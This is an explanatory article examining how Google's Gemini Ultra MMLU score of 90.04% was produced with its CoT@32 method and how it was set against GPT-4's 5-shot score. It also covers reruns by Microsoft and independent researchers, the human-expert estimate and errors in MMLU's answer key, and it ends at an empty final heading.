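# Google's claim that Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 and human experts on MMLU

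## What Google claimed and how an MMLU score is produced

Gemini is a family of large language models, AI systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Google announced the first version on 6 December 2023 in three sizes, Nano, Pro and Ultra. It compared Ultra, the largest, with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. The headline comparison used MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test from 2020 that covers 57 subjects. Google reported scores of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 89.8% for human experts.

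The two scores were produced in different ways. Google had Gemini write out 32 attempts at each question and drew its answer from them. GPT-4's score, which Google copied from OpenAI's reported results, came from one answer per question after five solved examples.

### The announcement

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI division Google DeepMind, called Ultra "the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU" in their launch post, *Introducing Gemini* (2023). They said a "new benchmark approach", which lets the model reason before it answers a hard question, brought "significant improvements over just using its first impression". They did not explain how the method worked or say what Ultra scored without it.

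They also wrote that Ultra beat the state of the art, meaning the best earlier result by any model, on 30 of 32 widely used benchmarks. The total is therefore not a count of wins over GPT-4. In *Gemini*, the technical report released the same day, Google's Gemini Team (2023) broke the total down into 10 of 12 text benchmarks, 9 of 9 for images, 6 of 6 for video and 5 of 5 for speech. Both misses were in text, where GPT-4 was strongest, and some of the text wins were narrow. Ultra scored 53.2% to GPT-4's 52.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but trailed it by 87.8% to 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

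The lead over human experts was also small. The Gemini Team reported an MMLU score of 90.04% for Ultra, 0.24 points above the 89.8% given for human experts. That difference is about 34 of the test's 14,079 scored questions, and the human figure is itself an estimate by the test's creators.

Hassabis made a stronger claim in speech, saying that Gemini was "as good as the best expert humans" in each of the 50 subject areas Google had tested. He presumably meant MMLU's 57 subjects, rounded down. An overall score cannot support this claim. A model that scores 91% in 56 subjects and 34% in the remaining one, which is close to guessing, averages (56 × 91 + 34) / 57 = 90%. The problem remains if every question counts equally, instead of every subject. A subject with 100 questions makes up 0.7% of the test, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose only 0.7 points.

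Uneven results of this sort do occur. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* and ran it on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. GPT-3 averaged 43.9%, with 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry. To back up his remark, Hassabis would have needed scores in every subject for both Gemini and the best human experts, but the 90.0% and the 89.8% are single overall figures.

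### The test

Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and six colleagues built MMLU because existing tests were becoming too easy for models. The top models passed human level on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, in about a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, almost as quickly. Hendrycks and his colleagues wanted to measure what a model had learned from the web pages and books in its training data, across subjects that people have to study.

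Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free sources online. Many were practice questions for real examinations, including the US medical licensing examination and the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use in graduate admissions. The subjects run from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a "no salesmen" sign and sets off an explosive charge buried in the driveway. The model has to pick the correct answer about whether he can recover damages.

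Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model's letter matches the answer key. This makes the test easy to mark and repeat, but a lucky guess counts as much as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

Hendrycks and colleagues divided the questions into three parts. Five per subject are solved examples to show the model. Another 1,540 form the validation split, which developers may use to choose their settings, and the remaining 14,079 produce the score. A developer who tried many settings on the scored questions and kept the best would get a score that partly reflected luck. Gemini's method had one such setting, the level of agreement required among the 32 attempts, and the Gemini Team wrote that they chose it on the validation split.

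### One question, four ways of answering

One high school mathematics question that Hendrycks and colleagues printed uses invented units. If four daps equal seven yaps, and five yaps equal three baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30.

The simplest procedure uses the model's greedy answer, the one it rates most likely. The tester gives the model a line naming the subject, then the question and its options, and then the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the tester compares the probabilities of the four letters. If the model gives A 22%, B 18%, C 35% and D 25%, the tester records C. The model answers with a single letter, without writing out any arithmetic first.

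In a 5-shot test, the tester puts five solved questions from the same subject before the new one in the model's input. These examples show the model the format and the kind of problem, but they don't change the model itself. The model still generates one answer per question, a single letter. The examples can change the score considerably. Hendrycks and colleagues measured about 37.7% for the largest GPT-3 without examples and 43.9% with them. OpenAI used five examples for GPT-4's 86.4%.

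Hendrycks and colleagues showed GPT-3 two solved examples before the question about daps, and it correctly answered C. It may have guessed, since it did poorly in high school mathematics as a whole and a guess would have been right one time in four.

In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning before its answer. For example, it might reason that 42 baps are 14 groups of three, each worth five yaps, which makes 70 yaps. Those are ten groups of seven, each worth four daps, which makes 40 daps, so the answer is C. The whole chain counts as one answer. Writing out the steps also creates chances for error. If the model multiplied 14 by four in the first step, it would get 56 yaps and then 32 daps. That isn't an option, so it might choose the nearest one, D.

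A majority vote guards against such slips. The tester has the model answer the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the chains of thought differ. If 19 of 32 chains end in C, eight in D, three in A and two in B, the tester records C. Voting works well when the model's wrong answers are spread across several options, so that the correct answer gets the most votes. It doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake most of the time, because that mistake then wins the vote.

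In a 5-shot run with greedy answers, the model gives a single letter for each of the test's 14,079 questions. Sampling 32 chains of thought per question requires 450,528 pieces of written reasoning. Google called its method CoT@32, for chain of thought with 32 samples. It works like a plain majority vote, except that it uses the greedy answer when too few of the samples agree.

Both procedures are legitimate ways to test a model. A greedy answer measures what the model can produce in one attempt, while a vote measures what it can produce with far more computation and a rule for combining the results. But Gemini Ultra's 90.0% and GPT-4's 86.4% came from different procedures as well as different models, so the scores alone don't show how much of the 3.6-point gap is due to each.

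### How Google displayed the two methods

On launch day, the Gemini Team's technical report had a table of text benchmarks in which they labeled Ultra's 90.04% "CoT@32", with a footnote on the method, and GPT-4's 86.4% "5-shot (reported)". The table also has scores for both models under each method.

It is less clear what visitors to Google's public pages could read that day. In the launch post, Google included a chart comparing Ultra with GPT-4 and explained in the caption that it had calculated GPT-4's numbers itself where OpenAI had reported none, but it did not mention prompting there. Google also displayed the three MMLU figures on its Gemini product page. In a copy of that page from 2024, Google labels GPT-4's figure "5-shot* (reported)", and the asterisk leads to a note that "evaluations of previous SOTA models use different prompting techniques" (SOTA stands for state of the art).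 The note is accurate, but readers could not tell from it how the prompting differed or how much that affected the scores.

It is unclear whether the label and the note were on the page on 6 December 2023. The 2024 copy advertises Gemini 1.5 and the Gemma models, which Google released in February 2024, so Google had revised the page at least once since the launch.

Critics knew about the mismatch from the first day. *Is Google's Gemini... legit?*, published in the newsletter AI News on 6 December 2023, reported that people were sceptical because the MMLU claim rested on a "32-shot" result. The term was wrong, since shots are solved examples in the prompt and Google's 32 were samples of the model's output, but the suspicion was justified. Critics could have found the method in the technical report, so their complaints do not prove what the product page looked like.

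The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?*, from the same month, criticised the launch post for comparing a CoT@32 score with a 5-shot score. It also relayed a reply from Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who pointed to the like-for-like figures in the technical report. Dean was right that Google had published them, but readers of the launch post had to open that long document to find them.

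### Release and press coverage

Nobody outside Google and its chosen testers could check the result at the time. On launch day Google put the middle-sized model, Pro, into its chatbot Bard and promised Ultra for early the next year. Ultra became available to the public on 8 February 2024, two months after the claim. Pichai and Hassabis also wrote that Google was still refining Ultra with further training, so the version the public used may not have been the one that scored 90.0%.

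Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought the main problem was the lack of access to Ultra, and considered the difference in prompting a minor detail by comparison. Writing a week after the launch in Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*, he also criticised the graph on Google's launch page for drawing a line through a few separate scores instead of using a bar chart. Microsoft had just answered Google with a higher MMLU score for GPT-4, using more elaborate prompting. Lambert objected that Microsoft could not try its technique on Ultra, so it had no fair comparison to offer either.

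Much of the press repeated the claim without explaining how Google had obtained the score. Gizmodo quoted Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, who told a press conference that Gemini had scored "over 90%" and was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. It ran the quotation beside Google's chart comparing Ultra with GPT-4. Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* reported the 90.0% as fact and attributed the comparison with human experts to Google. It usefully cautioned that Ultra would not be available until the following year, but did not mention the method behind the score.

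After the launch, Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Ultra* still described the model as the first to outperform human experts on MMLU, without naming the method used to produce the score.

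## What Google's technical report shows

The technical report, *Gemini*, has four like-for-like comparisons of Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU. Two are in the main table of text benchmarks, and two are in an appendix where the Gemini Team compared greedy answers and majority voting with its own method. Gemini Ultra won one of the four, using Google's method.

### The scores side by side

| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead (points) |
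|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% (reported by OpenAI) | −2.7 |
| Greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |
| Majority vote, 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | about 87.3% | about −2.3 |
| Uncertainty-routed chain of thought (CoT@32) | 90.04% | 87.29% | +2.75 |

Google got the 87.29% by testing GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid API in November 2023, and presumably got GPT-4's greedy and voting figures the same way. GPT-4's voting figure is approximate because the Gemini Team wrote only that voting alone achieved the gains of the full method.

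GPT-4's 2.7-point lead in the 5-shot row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google measured Gemini Ultra's score and OpenAI measured GPT-4's. When Google tested both models with greedy decoding, GPT-4 led by only 0.2 points, or about 28 of the 14,079 questions. That is a statistical tie, since a score of 84% on that many questions has a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way.

Google's greedy score for GPT-4 is also 2.2 points below the figure OpenAI reported, while Ultra's greedy and 5-shot scores are only 0.3 points apart. The Gemini Team did not explain the GPT-4 discrepancy or state how many solved examples it used in the greedy runs. OpenAI may have changed the model between March and November, or Google may have worded the prompt differently. The voting row is better evidence for GPT-4 because Google ran both models there and GPT-4 scored about 2.3 points higher.

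How much of the 3.6-point headline gap came from the method depends on whether the method or the model is changed first, because CoT@32 raised Ultra's score far more than GPT-4's. Moving GPT-4 from 5-shot to CoT@32 adds 0.9 points, and replacing it with Ultra then adds 2.75, so the model accounts for about three quarters of the gap. In the opposite order, replacing GPT-4 with Ultra at 5-shot loses 2.7 points, and moving Ultra to CoT@32 then gains 6.3, so the method accounts for more than the whole gap.

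The claim about human experts also depends on the method. With a plain majority vote over the same number of samples, Ultra scored 4.8 points below the 89.8% estimated for experts.

Gemini Pro also improved, from 71.8% at 5-shot to 79.13% with the same method and eight samples. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older and cheaper model, scored 70% at 5-shot. Pro's lead over it is less than two points when both models answer 5-shot, and about nine points when Pro's higher score is used. The report gives a CoT@32 score for only one rival model, GPT-4.

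### How uncertainty routing works

The Gemini Team called its method uncertainty-routed chain of thought. For each question, the tester does the following:

1. Get the model's greedy answer.
2. Sample 32 chains of thought and note the letter at the end of each.
3. Work out what share of the chains end in the commonest letter.
4. If that share is above a preset threshold, record the commonest letter. If not, record the greedy answer.

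The idea is that a vote is weak evidence when the model's answers often disagree. The Gemini Team suspected that in such cases the chain-of-thought answers might be less accurate than the greedy answer.

In the earlier example about daps and baps, 19 of 32 chains (59%) ended in C. With a threshold of 50%, the tester would use the majority answer, and with a threshold of 70%, the tester would use the greedy answer instead. Both answers were C, so the threshold makes no difference there. Routing can only change a model's score on questions where its greedy answer and its majority answer differ.

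The Gemini Team chose a separate threshold for each model on the 1,540 validation questions. A tester can do this by trying a range of thresholds on those questions and applying the one with the best score, unchanged, to the scored questions. At the lowest threshold, the method always uses the majority vote, and at a threshold that no vote can pass, it always uses the greedy answer. If the search includes both extremes, routing cannot do worse than either on the validation questions, and it should rarely do much worse on the scored questions.

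Choosing separate thresholds was fair to GPT-4, since one that suited Ultra might have lowered GPT-4's score. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation for Ultra's five-point gain over voting, because choosing a single number on 1,540 questions leaves little room for luck. The appendix does not give the thresholds or how often each model fell back on its greedy answer.

### Why routing helped Gemini and not GPT-4

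Google combined a method that scored 84% with one that scored 85% and got 90%, which is possible if each does well on different questions. The split in the following example is invented, but the totals match Ultra's real scores. Suppose the samples reach a consensus on 80 out of 100 questions.

| Invented example | Vote correct | Greedy correct | Routing uses | Routing correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
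| 80 questions with consensus | 76 | 70 | Vote | 76 |
| 20 questions without consensus | 9 | 14 | Greedy | 14 |
| All 100 questions | 85 | 84 | | 90 |

Routing uses the vote on the 80 consensus questions and the greedy answer on the other 20. It beats greedy answering by six points because the vote gets 76 of the 80 right, while greedy answering gets 70. It beats voting by five points because greedy answering gets 14 of the other 20 right, while the vote gets 9.

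The same holds for any split. Write V and G for the number of questions that the vote and the greedy answer get right, with *c* for consensus questions and *n* for the rest. Then:

- Routing = V*c* + G*n*
- Routing − greedy = (V*c* + G*n*) − (G*c* + G*n*) = V*c* − G*c*
- Routing − vote = (V*c* + G*n*) − (V*c* + V*n*) = G*n* − V*n*

So in Google's actual run, Ultra's greedy answers got about 700 more questions right than its votes did among those without consensus. At least 5% of the test must have fallen below the threshold for that to happen. If the share was close to 5%, the greedy answers were nearly all right and the votes nearly all wrong. If it was 20%, as in the example, the greedy answers were right 70% of the time and the votes 45%. Either way, Ultra did much worse on a sizeable group of questions after writing out its reasoning.

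This is hard to reconcile with the launch post, in which Pichai and Hassabis credited the higher score to more careful thought about difficult questions. The questions on which the samples disagreed were probably among the harder ones, and on those the method discarded the reasoning and used the model's greedy answer, which was produced without reasoning. Reasoning did help on the questions where the samples agreed. When Google used reasoning on every question and chose the answer by a vote among the samples, Ultra gained only one point over its greedy answers.

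For GPT-4, the same arithmetic gives a gain of 3.1 points on the consensus questions and roughly zero on the rest. In the invented example, GPT-4 might get 76 of the 80 consensus questions right by voting and 73 with greedy answers, and 11 of the other 20 either way. Voting and routing would then both score 87, and greedy answers 84. The best threshold for GPT-4 may instead have been so low that routing almost always kept the vote, which would make it nearly the same procedure as voting. Google's published figures fit both explanations. In either case, routing did not improve on voting because GPT-4's greedy answers were no better overall than its votes on the questions where routing used them.

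### The criticism and Google's reply

Bindu Reddy, the founder of Abacus AI, pointed out the role of routing early. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Fools Everyone with Gemini* quotes her objections that testers normally use 5-shot prompts on MMLU, that Google had "invented a different methodology", and that Ultra came out ahead only with "uncertainty routing". The appendix supports her last two points, and most of the rivals' scores in the main table are 5-shot. But she also concluded that "GPT-4 is still better than Gemini Ultra". One test can't establish that, especially one on which the two models' greedy scores were level.

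*Gemini vs. GPT4*, a thread by patrickvonplaten on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, listed four tests on which both models were given the same number of solved examples. Ultra led by 0.3 points on competition mathematics and 0.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It trailed by 2.7 on MMLU and 7.5 on HellaSwag. He concluded that Gemini was "not really" better. His list is a fairer guide than the headline claim, but GPT-4's scores came from OpenAI on the two tests it won and from Google's own runs on the two it lost.

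The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, described the same "catch" in the MMLU result in *Gemini 1.0* and joked about how conveniently a score of 90.04% cleared 90%, a margin of about six questions. A score just above a round number proves nothing by itself, though his suspicion is understandable. If the Gemini Team chose the threshold on the validation split, as it wrote, it did not adjust that setting to get the final score above 90%, but it could still choose which of its methods to headline.

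Other critics, like AI News, mistook the 32 samples for solved examples. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, called the MMLU result misleading in *Google's Multimodal Challenger*, but attributed it to "32 examples". Lambert wrote of "32-shot learning" in Interconnects. The mistake was easy to make because Google's table put "CoT@32" next to "5-shot".

Dean replied that the technical report had the like-for-like figures, which is a good answer to anyone who accused Google of hiding the data. As The Algorithmic Bridge pointed out, Ultra scored higher with CoT@32, but GPT-4 scored higher with 5-shot prompts. Google published the 5-shot result in the same table as Ultra's best score.

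The technical report does not answer the complaint about the headline well. Google had measured GPT-4's 87.29% in November, before the launch, and could have used it in the launch chart so that both scores came from the same method. Ultra would still have led, by 2.75 points instead of 3.6. Google instead used the lower of GPT-4's two scores and the higher of Ultra's. The Decoder noted that Google's stage presentation also left out that Ultra beat GPT-4 with only one of the two prompting methods.

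Google devised the CoT@32 method used in the matched comparison, and the Gemini Team featured it as the one that gave Ultra its highest accuracy. GPT-4 got its own threshold but not a method designed around its strengths. Microsoft supplied one within days, and The Decoder reported that it raised GPT-4's score to 90.10%. The CoT@32 row is therefore good evidence that Ultra did better than GPT-4 with this method, but it does not establish that Ultra's best possible score was higher.

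One reasonable defence of elaborate methods is that a quick answer can understate what a model is able to do. In *Reinforcement Inference* (2026), DeepSeek-v3.2 answered 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and then made a second, more deliberate attempt where its first answer was uncertain. Accuracy rose from 60.72% to 84.03% without further training. This approach is close to the reverse of Google's, which falls back on the quick answer when the model is uncertain. The 23-point rise still supports Google's decision to test Ultra with more than a single quick answer, but it is also a strong reason not to compare one model's elaborate score with another's simple one.

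In the same week, critics attacked Google's six-minute demonstration video, in which Gemini appeared to respond to speech and video in real time. According to Analytics India Magazine, a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the team had used still frames and typed prompts. Bouchard (2023) noted in *Google DeepMind releases Gemini* that Google later unlisted the video.

### Mismatches on other tests

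Google also compared scores from different methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, as it had on MMLU. The Gemini Team wrote that Ultra reached 94.4% with chain of thought and majority voting, against an earlier best of 92% "with the same prompting technique". But their table lists different methods for the two scores. Ultra's score is labelled "Maj1@32", a majority vote over 32 samples. GPT-4's is labelled "SFT & 5-shot CoT", which means that OpenAI had given the model extra training on examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then shown it five solved problems with written reasoning.

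On a generous reading, the shared technique was chain of thought. But the sentence also mentions voting, which only Ultra used. It is hard to tell which model the mismatch favoured, since voting probably helped Ultra and the extra training probably helped GPT-4. The 2.4-point difference is therefore weak evidence that either model was better. The 2024 copy of Google's product page shows the two scores side by side without the methods.

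The comparison on DROP, a reading test, has a smaller flaw. Ultra scored 82.4 with a variable number of solved examples in the prompt, while GPT-4 scored 80.9 with three.

Google's public comparison with GPT-4 was more careful on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, than on MMLU. Ultra scored 62.4% on MMMU with a majority vote and 59.4% with one answer per question, while the version of GPT-4 that accepts images scored 56.8% with one answer. In the introduction to the technical report, the Gemini Team used the higher figure and claimed a lead of more than five points. Pichai and Hassabis gave the 59.4% in the launch post, and Google put it beside GPT-4's 56.8% on the product page, a fair comparison that reduced the lead to 2.6 points. For MMLU, Google publicized scores obtained by different methods and gave the matched scores only in the technical report.

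Two models' scores are not fully comparable even with identical prompting, because the models may have learned from different material. The Gemini Team tested this on HellaSwag, a common-sense test on which Ultra had scored below GPT-4. It trained Ultra for a hundred more steps on web pages related to the test's training questions, and Ultra's score rose to 96.0% with one solved example in the prompt. GPT-4 scored 92.3% when Google tested it with one solved example. The Gemini Team took this as a sign that results depend heavily on what is in the training data. It wrote that it had removed test questions from Gemini's training data, but it could not inspect GPT-4's.

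### The claim since the launch

The 2024 revision of the technical report and the current copy of *Gemini*, which has a 2025 copyright date, both still present Ultra as the first model to reach human-expert performance on MMLU. They also still include the statement about "the same prompting technique" on GSM8K.

The 90.04% score seems to come from an earlier stage of Ultra than the version Google released to the public in February 2024. In the revised table, the Gemini Team marked the scores that came from post-trained models, which Google had trained further to make them useful and safe in its products, but it did not mark the MMLU scores.

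The launch post is also still online, with the human-expert claim and the unexplained "new benchmark approach". Google lists one update to the post, dated 13 December 2023, a week after critics pointed out the mismatch. That update added some messaging apps to a passage about a phone feature.

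## What reruns by others and audits of MMLU show

### Microsoft's rerun of GPT-4

Microsoft researchers reported new MMLU scores for GPT-4 in the post *Steering at the Frontier* on 12 December 2023, six days after the Gemini launch. They wrote that the whole exercise had taken "just a couple of days".

Microsoft started from Medprompt, a prompting method it had developed for medical questions. Medprompt includes a majority vote over several chains of thought, and Microsoft shuffles the four options before each call to guard against the model favouring a particular letter. In the question about daps and baps, 40 might be option C in one call and option A in the next, and the tester counts both as votes for 40.

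GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with 20. Both scores are below Ultra's 90.04%, and also below the 89.8% for human experts. Microsoft then extended the method, called the new version Medprompt+, and got 90.10%. It works roughly like this:

1. Run Medprompt to get an answer from several chains of thought.
2. Put the same question to the model with a simpler prompt.
3. Look up how confident the model is in each candidate answer, using the probabilities it assigns.
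4. Settle on a final answer with a policy that weighs both sets of results. GPT-4 itself helps to run this policy.

If the chains of thought split evenly between C and D, but the simple prompt gives C a probability of 95%, that probability is a reason to choose C. A count of the votes does not include it.

In December 2023, outsiders could not have reproduced Microsoft's Medprompt+ score, the one score that beat Ultra. Medprompt+ needs the model's underlying probabilities, which the public API did not yet expose for GPT-4. Microsoft published scripts and said access would follow soon. It acknowledged that Google had combined complex and simple prompts in a related way, but Google measured uncertainty by counting how many of its samples agreed, which anyone can do from the model's written answers.

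Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was OpenAI's largest investor and sold GPT-4 through its own cloud service. It knew which score it had to beat, and it did not say in the post whether it had chosen its settings on the validation split. In its chart, Microsoft labeled the model GPT-4-1106, the November 2023 version known as GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI had reported the 86.4% that March for the original GPT-4. The rise to 90.10% may therefore be due partly to the newer model as well as to better prompting.

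The newer model probably explains much of why GPT-4 scored higher when Microsoft ran other tests. Without solved examples, GPT-4 scored 68.42% on the competition mathematics problems, about 15 points above the scores Google listed for both Ultra and GPT-4. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 scored 87.8% and Ultra scored 74.4%.

Microsoft could not try Medprompt+ on Ultra, so its 0.06-point lead on MMLU again compares two models under two different methods.

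### Independent tests of Gemini

Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023), a group mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, ran the first detailed third-party comparison in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*. Between 11 and 22 December, they tested Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. They left out Ultra because it was not yet public.

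In tests by Akter and colleagues, Gemini Pro scored 65.22% on MMLU with 5-shot prompts, 6.6 points below the 71.8% Google had reported. With chain of thought, it scored 62.09%, compared with Google's 79.13%. The second difference is less meaningful because Google used eight samples per question and its routing method, while Akter and colleagues used a single chain because repeated sampling would have cost too much.

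The 5-shot scores should be closer, as both teams nominally used the same procedure. Akter and colleagues attributed the difference to the wording of the prompts. They also took the first character of the model's output as its answer, so a model that began with "The answer is C" got no credit. Pro chose option D far too often, which they thought might mean Google had given it little training on multiple-choice questions.

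GPT-4 Turbo scored 80.48% in the same 5-shot test, about six points below OpenAI's figure for the original GPT-4, so Gemini models were not the only ones to score low in this setup. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.75%, only about two points below the 70% in Google's table. That put it ahead of Gemini Pro, whereas Google had reported Gemini Pro ahead.

Five months later, Mai and Liang (2024) at Stanford University got higher scores for both Pro and GPT-4. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, they retested 25 models with HELM, Stanford's open-source testing framework. They used all 57 subjects and gave every model the same five solved examples per subject.

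| Model | Reported, 5-shot | Akter and colleagues | Mai and Liang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 71.8% | 65.22% | 70.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70% | 67.75% (Turbo) | not listed |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 80.48% (Turbo) | 82.4% (June 2023 version) |

Mai and Liang's results differ between closed and open models. All eight closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, scored 1.4 to 5.0 points below their reported figures. Of the 17 models that anyone can download, 13 scored slightly above theirs. This is a reason to treat a closed model's reported score as uncertain by a few points, but it doesn't prove that the developers inflated their results. Some had tested private versions of their models, as Mai and Liang noted for GPT-4, and the Claude models needed different prompts because of restrictions in Anthropic's API or because they tended to answer in full sentences.

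Ultra's 83.7% at 5-shot is a score of this kind, and nobody seems to have run the Stanford test on Ultra. If it had lost 1.8 points in that test, as Pro did, it would have scored 81.9%, half a point below GPT-4's score there. It could also have lost four points, as GPT-4 did, and scored 79.7%.

Nobody appears to have published an independent MMLU score for Ultra. Mai and Liang did not list the model, although they discussed Google's headline claim and wrote that it "was not a controlled comparison". The public had been able to use Ultra through a chatbot subscription since February 2024, but a subscription does not allow the automated queries, about 14,000 of them, that an MMLU run takes. In *Gemini Ultra API Release*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user wrote that the model was available on Google's cloud service "for some people". Restricted access would explain the lack of independent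 scores, though one forum post is thin evidence for it.

Outsiders could not recheck Google's own run either. Akter and colleagues noted in December 2023 that Google had not released the exact evaluation details or the models' individual answers.

### Where the human-expert figure came from

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the 89.8% for human experts from the results of the real exams their questions came from, without having anyone take MMLU itself. They used the accuracy of a candidate at the 95th percentile of test-takers where that figure was available, and made "an educated guess" where it wasn't. They described the result as approximate.

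"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" gives only one exam figure for its estimate of human expert accuracy, about 87% on the US medical licensing examination. That exam supplied the questions for professional medicine, which has 272 scored questions, or 2% of the test. The paper does not identify which of the estimates for the other 56 subjects rest on exam results and which on guesses. Some must rest on guesses. The 895 scored questions in moral scenarios, for example, draw on ETHICS, a dataset the same researchers had built to test AI models, and there is no human exam to take a percentile from.

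Small errors in those guesses could erase Ultra's lead. If the guessed subjects make up half the test and the guesses are too low by half a point on average, the correct total is 90.05% instead of 89.8%, which is just above Ultra's score of 90.04%.

The 89.8% estimate is also closer to the score of a team with a strong exam candidate for each subject than to the score of any real person. Someone in the top 5% of medical candidates is unlikely to be in the top 5% in law, abstract algebra and dozens of other subjects. Many of the team's candidates would be students, since people mostly take licensing and entrance exams at the start of a career and several subjects are at high school level.

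Hendrycks and colleagues directly tested one group of people, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers scored 34.5%, about what someone would get by knowing one answer in eight and guessing the rest. Ultra therefore did far better than people without specialist knowledge, whichever prompting method Google used. The estimate of expert accuracy is too rough for a difference of 0.24 points to show whether Ultra also beat experts.

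### Errors in the answer key

Some answers in MMLU's key are wrong. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each subject. The experts looked for the original source of each question and compared the source's answer with MMLU's. They recorded whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the key marked that option as correct.

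After weighting the subjects by size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are flawed. That is about 910 of the 14,042 scored questions in the version they used. The original MMLU paper reported 14,079 scored questions.

| Flaw | Share of MMLU | Questions (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 347 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 62 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 87 |
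| Several correct options | 1.54% | 216 |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% | 199 |

Virology was the worst subject, with flaws in 57 of the 100 questions checked. The answer key was wrong in 33 of them. For one virology question, the keyed answer for preventing Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa. Professional law affects the overall score more because it is a much larger subject, with 1,534 questions, and contributes nearly three times as many flawed questions as virology. Its error rate is 18%, mostly because more than one option is correct. The experts found no errors in nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics.

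Experts can disagree about these judgments. When three annotators checked the same virology questions, their agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.96 in formal logic, where it is easier to prove an answer wrong.

Wrong answer keys matter most when scores are high. Even a model that always answered correctly would be marked wrong on the 1.42% of questions with a wrong key, so it could score at most about 98.6%. If it were also marked wrong on all the other flawed questions, it would score 93.5%. A model that scores 90% gets about 1,400 questions wrong by the key, and a good share of those errors may come from faults in the test.

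Faulty keys can also favor guessing over correct answers. A model that correctly answered all of the roughly 200 questions with a wrong key would score nothing on them. A model that guessed at random would match the key about 50 times and gain 0.36 points, which is more than Ultra's lead over the human experts.

The errors may have helped or hurt Ultra in that comparison. The human figure comes partly from real exams, whose official keys were presumably sound, while Google marked Ultra against MMLU's faulty ones, which would understate its ability. But a model may have memorised a faulty key from the web, which would raise its score. Gema and colleagues suspected this because some models did at least as well on the flawed questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones. However, most of the flawed questions in those subjects have several correct options, so a model could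 match the key without memorising it.

Gema and colleagues also reported that removing the flawed questions changed how models ranked. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, went from 16th to first. That jump is less dramatic than it sounds because the second ranking covers only ten models and 43 sound questions, and three questions separate first place from last. In human sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%, which removing the flawed questions can't explain. Only 17 of the 100 questions were flawed, so removing them could not have brought its score below 89%.

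The audit is therefore strong evidence that MMLU has hundreds of bad questions, but weaker evidence about which models those questions favour. Gema and colleagues did not rescore Ultra, and nobody outside Google could do so without Ultra's answers to individual questions.

Some of these errors were known before Google's launch. Gema and colleagues credit the YouTube channel AI Explained with pointing out several in 2023 while testing SmartGPT, a prompting system built on GPT-4. The channel reported that SmartGPT scored 89.0% on MMLU, almost the same as Microsoft's first result with Medprompt.

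### How much of a lead could be luck

Even with a perfect key, a score depends partly on which questions happen to be on the test. Statisticians measure this with the standard error, the typical distance between a score on one set of questions and the score on an unlimited supply of similar ones. For a score *p* on *n* questions:

Standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 14,042) ≈ 0.0025, or 0.25 points

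The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error, which gives Ultra's 90.04% a range of roughly 89.5% to 90.5%. Its lead of 0.24 points over the human figure of 89.8%, about 34 questions, is less than one standard error. A model with a true accuracy of 89.8% would score 90.04% or more about one time in six. This calculation treats the human estimate as exact, which favors Google's claim.

Microsoft's lead over Ultra was 0.06 points, or about eight questions. Both models answered the same questions, so the difference depends only on those that one got right and the other got wrong. If there were 700 of these, the standard error of the difference would be √700, or about 26 questions, which would make an eight-question lead a statistical tie.

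Chance does not explain the larger gaps. Ultra's lead over GPT-4 with Google's method and GPT-4's lead over Ultra at 5-shot are each more than six standard errors. These leads hold for the exact models, prompts and questions tested, but the standard error does not account for changes in the prompt. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts MMLU's sensitivity to prompt wording at around 4% to 5%, which is larger than any gap between Ultra and GPT-4 on this test.

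### Where MMLU stands now

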